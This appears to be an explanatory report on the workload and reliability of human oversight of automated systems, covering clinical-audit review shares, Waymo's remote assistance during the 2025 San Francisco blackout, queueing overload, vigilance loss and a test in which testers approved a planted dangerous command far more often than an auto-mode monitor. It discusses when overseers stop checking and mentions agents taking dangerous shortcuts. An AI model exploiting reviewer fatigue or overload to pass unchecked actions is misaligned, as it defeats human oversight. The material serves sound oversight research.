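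Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, obtained those figures by testing 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It also states how confident it is. Answers above a confidence threshold go straight through and the rest go to a reviewer, so that

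reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target to allow for luck. They then applied the threshold to the other half and required a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 76%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate unaided, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. The difference came from how well each model's stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each picked at random, Sonnet 5 stated higher confidence in the correct answer 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 60% of the time (chance is 50%). If reviewers picked cases at random, the formula would give a review share of 48% or 49% for both models at the same five-point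 margin. Choosing cases by stated confidence therefore reduced the review share by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about nine for GPT-5.4.

No clinicians reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the result depends on this assumption. They calculated that Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's, which needed more review, would require them to be right 80.5% of the time. Both arrangements exceeded the 76% target, but their estimated reliabilities differed, at 85.6% and 82.8%.

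Overshoot can even reverse a comparison between models. Two other models, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical unaided accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed a 61.9% review rate and MiniMax only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen gave far more reliability than the target required. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

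The amount of review needed can also rise steeply with the reliability target. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts clinical trial results into tables and sends cells to a reviewer when its agents disagree. Reviewing 15.6% of cells raised accuracy by 3.5 points, from 91.7% to 95.2%. Gaining another 2.8 points, to reach 98.0%, required reviewing 63.4% of cells in total. A review share therefore means little unless the reliability it achieves is also reported.

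Review share counts cases, not minutes, so a quick glance counts the same as a full re-examination. The measure also suits work that can wait for a reviewer. Someone who reviews an agent's work after it has finished cannot stop an email the agent sent halfway through.

### Toil

Google's site reliability engineers keep its online services running, and they have a name for the kind of upkeep they most want to get rid of. In the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Vivek Rau defines toil as work that tends to be manual, repetitive, automatable, reactive and without lasting value, and that grows in proportion to the service. The measure is

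toil share = hours spent on toil ÷ total working hours

Google's ceiling for toil is 50% of each engineer's time. The rest is meant for projects that reduce future toil or improve the service. Google's engineers reported spending about a third of their time on toil on average, but some reported none and others 80%. A team's average can therefore be well under the ceiling while one member spends most of their time on toil.

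The ceiling is useful because when a team exceeds it, Google can send the excess work back to the developers who built the service, which gives them a reason to fix the cause. An AI company could likewise send excess work back to the team that built an agent if overseers spend more than half their time on routine corrections.

Toil is only part of intervention load. Granting an agent the same access right for the fortieth time is toil, but deciding whether it should alter a live customer database probably isn't, because that takes judgement. A regime could therefore have almost no toil and still fail within a day without its experts.

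### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code show that any one of these counts can be misleading on its own. As users gain experience, they interrupt more often, going from about 5% of turns to 9%, but they also use full automatic approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn it on in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%.

Counting only approvals would suggest that experienced users oversee the agent less, while counting only interruptions would suggest that the agent needs more correction. Anthropic's explanation is that users stop checking each action in advance as they gain experience, and instead watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

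That explanation is plausible, but the data also fit others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The default settings require manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may be people changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

Anthropic also looked at other companies' agents that run on its models. It estimates that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. It regards these figures as upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving people when they did not. But Anthropic cannot see any review its customers do later.

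Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months. This suggests real improvement, but the success figure covers only those tasks, whereas the intervention figure is an average over sessions. Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, so the success figure is not an independent check.

### Why a falling count is ambiguous

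The problem with a falling count is easiest to see as a companion to the one-line formula for harm:

corrections = errors × catch rate

A falling count can therefore mean fewer errors or less checking.

The second measurement needed is the catch rate, the share of errors that overseers correct. Independent auditors can estimate it by re-examining a random sample of the actions that nobody corrected. Suppose overseers correct 100 errors in January and 50 in December, and auditors estimate that another five got through in January. If they estimate that three got through in December, total errors have fallen from 105 to 53 and the catch rate is still about 95%. If they estimate 55, the system is still making 105 errors a month and the catch rate has dropped to 48%.

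Audits need large samples when errors are rare. If one uncorrected action in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and an auditor would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors may also share the overseers' blind spots. Planted tests take less work because the organisers know where the errors are and only have to count how many the overseers catch, as researchers did when they showed dangerous commands to reviewers.

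Data on task success are much easier to collect, but they are weaker evidence, because overseers who have stopped looking will not notice when an agent finishes its jobs by taking dangerous shortcuts.

### When the count is public

California has tried making an intervention count public. Rules that took effect in 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails and the autonomous mode switches off, or when the test driver has to take over for safety.

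Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. In the 2019 rankings, the Chinese company Baidu placed above Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against 13,000. But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million miles. With six events, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so its lead could easily have been due to chance.

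Companies criticised the measure too. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless-car company Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. A company can improve its figure by driving on easy roads, and it has to judge for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. Presto's "non-intervention" rate had a similar weakness because it ignored the company's off-site workers.

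The worst incentive is the test driver's, who has a reason to wait a little longer before grabbing the wheel if every takeover makes the company look bad. A target for fewer interventions can therefore make overseers act less safely without improving the car.

Disengagement reports also don't count remote help, because the car's autonomous mode stays on while a remote worker advises it. In an inquiry that ran through February and March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the proportion that changed what the car was going to do. His office reports that all seven declined to say how often their remote staff intervene.

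They gave different reasons. Asked about frequency, Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, wrote only that it "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility wrote that the figure is confidential and changes constantly as the technology improves. It added that, without a standard, companies' numbers are not comparable and could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information.

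California's experience partly supports May Mobility's point about comparability, but this is a reason for a common definition rather than for publishing nothing. May Mobility records every proposal its remote staff make and regularly queries a database of their interactions, and Aurora records every session, so both companies could calculate a rate.

Motional's letter came closest to giving a number. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. The drop suggests that the cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they need less help overall, because a share can fall when other kinds of request increase.

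The companies said more about what remote staff do. Motional described a car that meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends remote staff a request for help with a proposed plan. A remote worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car carries out the plan only if its own sensors show it is safe. At May Mobility, staff suggest or approve manoeuvres that may fall outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

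The senator's office argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies answer that the car does all the driving and can reject bad advice. Both could be right, because a car may make every decision about steering and braking and still be unable to finish many of its trips without advice.

### Figures to report together

No single figure is enough, but a small set can cover most of the gaps.

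| Figure | How to obtain it | What a reader could mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and difficulty of work | Actions, operating hours and a breakdown by type of task | Easier or less work for a better system |
| Interventions per thousand actions, by kind | Separate logs of refusals, corrections, answers to requests and later repairs | Fewer refusals for less human work |
| Human minutes per operating hour, on average and in the busiest hour | Time records that include watching and upkeep of monitors | A few long repairs for a light load |
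| Catch rate | Planted tests or audits of uncorrected actions | Inattentive overseers for a safe system |
| Harms and task success | Checks by people who did not oversee the work | Frequent intervention for effective intervention |
| Neglect tolerance, and what the system does when it runs out | Timed periods without attention, at first in a setting where failure is harmless | A system that stops safely for one that carries on |

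A regime that reviews finished cases should also report its review share at two or more levels of reliability and the measured accuracy of its reviewers. Whoever publishes the figures should fix the definitions in advance and recalculate earlier years if the definitions change. Otherwise a company could halve its reported intervention rate by no longer counting advice as intervention.

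## What happens when requests outrun the staff

Waymo's ceiling of 1.8 minutes of remote help per ride is an average over whole weeks. A team can have plenty of staff on average and still fail on an evening when requests for help arrive faster than people can answer them and a queue builds up.

### How a queue forms

The simplest model of a queue needs only the arrival rate (how many requests come in per minute), the service time (how long one worker spends on a request) and the number of staff. Together these give the utilisation, the share of the staff's working capacity that is in use:

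utilisation = arrival rate × service time ÷ number of staff

For example, a team of 70 people who each take 30 seconds per request can clear 140 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, utilisation is 71%.

Queues form even below 100% because requests arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. A chance cluster of requests creates a backlog, and only spare capacity can clear it. A worker who is busy 95% of the time has half as much spare capacity as one who is busy 90% of the time, so the same backlog lasts about twice as long. For a single worker, if arrivals are random and service times vary widely (in the standard model, exponentially), the long-run average is

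average wait = service time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 30-second requests, that is 30 seconds at 50% utilisation, 4.5 minutes at 90% and 9.5 minutes at 95%.

A large pool does much better, because a request has to wait only when everyone is busy at once. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the formula for pools a century ago, for telephone exchanges. For the team of 70 it gives these long-run averages:

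| Requests a minute | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 0.5% | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 120 | 86% | 15% | 0.4 seconds |
| 130 | 93% | 44% | 2.6 seconds |
| 138 | 98.6% | 86% | 26 seconds |
| 139 | 99.3% | 93% | 56 seconds |

The first 30 extra requests a minute add less than three seconds to the average wait, but the next nine add almost a minute. Waiting time is therefore a poor warning sign for a large team. A manager who sees answers arriving within three seconds may not notice that spare capacity has fallen from 40 requests a minute to 10.

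Above 140 requests a minute, the queue keeps growing, so there is no long-run average wait. At 180 a minute, it grows by 40 every minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about 8.6 minutes to reach the front. If arrivals then fall back to 100 a minute, the team needs another half hour to clear the backlog, and if they fall only to 130, it needs two hours.

### Why staffing for the average fails

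If 3,000 cars each asked for help once every half hour, they would make 100 requests a minute. If they asked independently of one another, the number of requests per minute would have a standard deviation of only 10. Requests would exceed 140 a minute in only two or three minutes a month, and the queue would clear almost immediately, so seventy staff would seem more than enough.

The calculation fails when one outside event makes many cars send requests at once. Suppose 800 cars in one city each send one extra request every ten minutes during a blackout. That adds 80 requests a minute, for a total of 180. The unfamiliar scenes may also take longer to judge. If the average service time rises from 30 to 40 seconds, the team's capacity drops from 140 requests a minute to 105, and the queue grows by 75 a minute instead of 40.

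In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that it tracks requests by city, time of day and projected trips and mileage to make sure it has enough staff. These forecasts work well for a busy Friday night, but data from ordinary Fridays is little help in predicting requests during a blackout. Waymo also spreads its remote staff over four sites and reassigns work if one goes down. This protects it against losing a site, which is a different problem from a surge in demand. *Saturation* (2025), a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, points out that a company can rent more computers at short notice but can't add trained human operators as quickly.

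According to the same letter, Waymo's cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests themselves before a remote worker answers. This is another weak point, because the staff's workload depends heavily on how often the cars manage it. Suppose cars make 500 requests a minute and resolve 80% themselves, leaving 100 for the staff. If an unusual event cuts the share the cars resolve to 64%, the staff face 180, even though the cars make no more requests than before.

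### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

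Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or bring them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

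According to the filing, cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, people had to retrieve the car. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, the cars were stationary for more than 53 hours in total.

Waymo says that not all of the counted stops happened at dark signals. Some may have been due to other drivers' erratic behaviour, heavy traffic or routine conditions such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help, but Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was needed. It also says that the retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic.

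The number counts long stops, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, so there were about two stops per car. Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

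The filing does not include reply times, the number of requests or the number of staff on duty, so outsiders cannot calculate the utilisation of Waymo's staff that evening. Waymo and its competitors keep reply times and request numbers private. The figure of about 70 remote staff for 3,000 vehicles dates from February 2026 and covers every city where Waymo operates.

### What the city saw

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency (SFMTA) identified 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks this is an undercount, because staff had more urgent things to do than file reports. In seven of the incidents, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes.

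A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The ambulance crew set out at 5:14 pm, and city staff first called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 pm. They called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a Waymo team would arrive. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between roughly 3 and 8 pm and spent most of the call time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. So the hotline meant to deal with the consequences of the first queue also had a queue. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

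Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. People may have reported some stoppages late, but cars on their way to a depot also still had to pass through dark intersections.

### Software failure or management failure

Before Waymo gave its explanation, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo instead blamed the number of requests. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, had already told reporters that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure", Fortune reported. He thought Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began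 to have trouble.

Koopman's reading fits Waymo's account, since the cars stopped and waited as they were meant to. But Waymo had programmed them to send requests to staff at dark signals, and that software decision made safe operation in a blackout depend on how many people were on shift. Waymo had built this cautious check for a small fleet and kept it as the fleet grew. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the event was too unusual to foresee, saying "California loses power all the time."

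The illustrative queue shows how much Koopman's point about timing matters. If managers act five minutes after arrivals reach 180 a minute, 200 requests are waiting and a new one waits about a minute and a half. If they act after 55 minutes, roughly how long Waymo took, the queue holds 2,200 requests and the wait is almost 16 minutes. Any overloaded queue grows this way until someone reduces arrivals or adds capacity, but these figures are not estimates of Waymo's real delays.

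Waymo's main fixes aim to reduce the number of requests and notice surges sooner. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals surge. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo product director said that in a regionwide outage, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

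Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents but did not say how many staff it had added. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives also declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers the company has relative to its fleet. From July 2026, state law requires that emergency services be able to reach a person on the hotline within 30 seconds.

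Waymo seems to have acted sooner in a later emergency. When a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, the company had already reduced its fleet, and it paused service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The blackout fixes would not have helped much, because a car blocked by water cannot get through even with permission to cross the intersection.

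### Overload that outlasts its cause

In the simple queue, the backlog starts to shrink as soon as arrivals fall below capacity. But in some computer systems, a trigger such as a burst of traffic causes an overload, and a feedback loop then sustains it after the trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this a metastable failure and proposed a common framework for such failures. Brooker (2021) objected that the paper overstated its novelty, because control engineers and health-care researchers, among others, already knew of such problems.

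*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains how ordinary efforts to save money can make a system vulnerable. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the service can now take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails while the service is taking 3,000 requests a second, the database receives ten times as many as it can answer. The cache may then stay empty if it refills only from answers that arrive in time.

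Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable, and added one from inside Twitter. Most reports that gave a duration described outages of more than an hour, and one outage lasted over three days. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable. In more than half of the cases, the feedback loop consisted of retries, in which a program that gets no answer sends its request again.

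*Analyzing Metastable Failures* by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) contains a small simulation of how retries do this. A server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to five. A server whose queue could hold 150 requests still had not recovered when the simulation ended half an hour later, but one whose queue could hold only 35 did recover.

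The longer queue is worse because requests wait longer in it. The server handles ten requests a second, so a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear. By the time the server answers, the client has given up and sent another request, so the server stays busy but does almost no useful work. With up to six attempts per request, five new requests a second can turn into 30, three times what the server can handle. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so any request that gets in receives its answer in time.

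The usual remedy is to reduce the load, which operators did directly in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. But in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this can leave the cause in place. They simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step under a normal load of 30, with a retry every four steps. After a large enough surge, the backlog kept growing even though the load had returned to 30, because the server was spending its time on retries of requests it had already served. They recommend serving original requests before retries, or making clients wait longer between attempts.

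The same thing could happen to human overseers. If each AI system waiting for an answer from the team of 70 asked again about every five minutes, and staff could not tell repeats from new requests, 200 waiting systems would add 40 requests a minute. That is all the spare capacity the team has at its normal load of 100 requests a minute. With more than 200 systems waiting, the backlog would keep growing even after the surge ended. At 180 requests a minute, the backlog would reach that size in about five minutes. Showing staff only one entry per waiting system would stop repeats from adding to their workload, without hiring anyone.

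Coding agents could create a similar loop without repeating the same request. An agent that gets no answer may try another approach that also needs approval, which adds to the reviewers' work. Developers can prevent this by limiting the agent to one open request at a time.

### Whether the blackout was a metastable failure

Some of the ingredients were present in San Francisco. Waymo's remote staff had coped with smaller outages, so the weakness went unnoticed until a large one. A feedback loop is also plausible, because cars waiting for answers added to the congestion, and congestion can stop other cars and make them ask for help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those due to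 a shortage of staff. The dispatchers who called the hotline again when no help came were in a sense retrying their requests, although 31 calls are few compared with the 1,593 stops.

The event lacks the defining feature of metastable failure, though, because the trigger was still present when Waymo suspended service. Parts of the city still had no power. The event therefore doesn't show whether the backlog would have lasted if power had returned at 5:30 pm. Waymo does not report that its cars sent repeated requests. A late answer was also still useful to a waiting car, unlike a late answer to a computer program whose request has timed out. Most stopped cars did get moving again. Simple overload explains everything in the public record, and Surfing Complexity interprets the event that way.

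Waymo could probably settle the question from its own logs. If each car's request rate rose as more cars stopped nearby, even where the signals were working, congestion was generating requests. If the rate depended only on how many dark signals a car met, there was no feedback loop.

Physical feedback may have played a larger part on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A car with a flat battery stays in the road after the original jam has cleared, and it may hold up other cars until their batteries run down too. This is closer to the metastable pattern, though it is unclear whether one dead car led to another.

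### Handling fewer cases by hand

Load shedding means turning away or simplifying some of the work so that the rest gets done in time. A web service can refuse requests, but whoever runs an oversight regime also has to decide what happens to the AI system that sent the request. Leaving the system stopped is sensible if waiting is harmless, but it caused the trouble in San Francisco. Running fewer systems reduces requests without anyone approving requests they haven't reviewed, but cars already on the road still need help getting back.

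Another option is to approve some requests automatically when staff are overloaded. In the illustrative surge, approving 50 of the 180 requests a minute this way would leave 130, which the team can handle with an average wait of under three seconds. But if staff would have refused one in 500 of the automatically approved requests, this policy would let through one action every ten minutes that a person would have stopped. Whether that is better than leaving 1,200 systems waiting depends on what the systems are doing.

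Waymo's blackout setting sheds load in this way, since the car no longer asks for confirmation at a dark signal. To judge how much safety this gives up, one would need to know how often remote staff had told cars to wait. If staff almost always agreed with the car, the checks were mostly adding delay, but if they sometimes prevented a dangerous crossing, Waymo has removed a useful check in the conditions that called for it. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show which is true, because they may include cars that crossed only after a person had confirmed that it was safe.

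In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (2026), Conklin, Gao and North propose a more selective version for submarine crews who monitor their vessel's computer network for attacks. In their scheme, software estimates how busy the operator is from data the submarine already records, such as depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has changed course. The software also estimates the risk of each alert. It can then handle the alert automatically and log it, show the operator the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full review or pass the case to experts on shore. As the operator gets busier, the software handles more of the low-risk alerts automatically.

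Because an attack may do most damage when the crew is busiest, Conklin and colleagues estimate exposure to attack separately from workload. When the submarine's outside connections are active, the software sends the operator more alerts, however busy the crew is. Workload raises the bar only for low-value alerts. Nobody has tested this design yet, and Conklin and colleagues describe its central assumption, that such data can predict when people review badly, as a hypothesis.

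They also warn that the scheme may train operators to approve without reading. If software handles most cases and is usually right, people learn to trust its recommendations in the cases they still see, especially when they have several other tasks. An operator who has stopped reading can clear requests quickly, so the queue looks healthier than before.

Staff can produce the same effect without any new software. If the team of 70 cut its average time per request from 30 seconds to 23, it could clear 180 a minute and no lasting backlog would form. A manager who tracked only waiting times would think the team had coped well with the surge. But if staff saved those seven seconds by spending less time looking at the scene, the catch rate has probably fallen. Service times and refusal rates should therefore be on the same display as the queue.

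Conklin and colleagues require their system to keep a record of every case it handles automatically, so someone can check later whether the case should have gone to a person. They also want it to send some of these cases to the operator anyway, to keep people in practice. In the illustrative surge, sending back one in 50 of the automatic approvals would add one request a minute and raise utilisation from 93% to 94%. These checks can reveal mistakes in what the software lets through, but not whether anyone is still reading the other 130 requests a minute.

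## When overseers are present but no longer checking

A team can answer every request within seconds and still approve actions it should have refused. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. People overlook dangers because they are tired, but also because dangers are rare, because they trust the system and have other work to do, or because they have lost the skills that checking requires. Rest will help reviewers who are tired, but not those who no longer understand the work.

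### Attention fades within half an hour

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Observers had to report when it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

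In Mackworth's two-hour watch, observers' detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts the early drop at about 10%. That is a modest loss, but the observers had one simple thing to watch for and knew exactly what it looked like.

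In Mackworth's tests, a half-hour break restored observers' performance completely. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged observers to try harder, and detection rose sharply. The improvement probably came from the interruption rather than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that breaks, phone calls and performance feedback all worked for Mackworth, but urging people to be especially attentive did not. A company should therefore expect scheduled breaks to help its reviewers more than telling them to be more careful.

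Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. Two teams tested this in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. What might help AI oversight depends on which of these is happening. Making refusal easier might help a reviewer who notices a suspicious command but hesitates to refuse it, but it won't help a reviewer who has not read the command.

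*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when harmless background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An agent that asks many trivial questions could therefore make its users worse at noticing the dangerous ones.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

Mackworth's signals vanished if nobody noticed them, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it, much as an X-ray stays in view until the screener moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between vigilance tasks and medical screening, where only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. However, people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like, which is known as the prevalence effect.

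People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose four-fold. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a similar effect in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the cases. The cancers were no harder to see in the clinic, though the clinic and the test session may have differed in other ways.

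The effect can be much larger for the rarest targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise.

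Eye-tracking helps to explain the misses. When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there and become less willing to report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Sometimes people miss targets partly because they get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it before they have finished looking. An overseer who has clicked "approve" forty times in a row could easily click it again before they have finished checking.

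The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it produced more false alarms.

A safer AI system can still cause less harm overall, even if its overseers miss a larger share of its failures. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose four-fold, so the number of missed targets fell by a factor of about 12. But people who judge the oversight regime by its improving record may credit the overseers with safety that now comes mostly from the AI system.

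### Trust, competing tasks and lost practice

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. In a 2010 research review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained it in terms of attention, according to *Human in the Loop or Rubber Stamp?*, an article by the consultancy Innovation Vista. Complacency is mainly a problem when people have several tasks at once, because the machine that seldom fails is the easiest to neglect.

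Older experiments show how competing tasks affect detection, though they did not test trust in a machine. Some of Mackworth's observers had to listen for a telephone call while they watched the clock, and they did worse overall even though only one call came. In 1963 Jerison asked people to watch three displays, and their detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for hours and found little or no decline, but their observers missed signals throughout. An engineer supervising five coding agents may therefore miss things from the start of the day, before tiredness could be the reason.

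Loss of skill takes longer to develop. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the exceptions. People then get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when their help matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

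Bainbridge's case rests on argument rather than experiment, and there is still little direct evidence for AI agents. The developers' shortcuts show that they relied on the agent, but not that they had lost the ability to check it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's commands. Still, if skills fade, a half-hour break won't restore them, and people who learn a job with an agent from the beginning may never acquire them.

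### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

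Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The monitor behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

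| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

These figures call for caution, partly because Anthropic makes auto mode and published them to explain why it was becoming the default. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, and clearly dangerous ones may be easier for a monitor to catch than a real agent's subtler mistakes. An earlier version of the monitor caught 83% of 52 real dangerous actions. A monitor that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command, so the catch rate needs to be read with the false-alarm rate. The announcement gives no false-alarm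 rate for this experiment, though the earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions.

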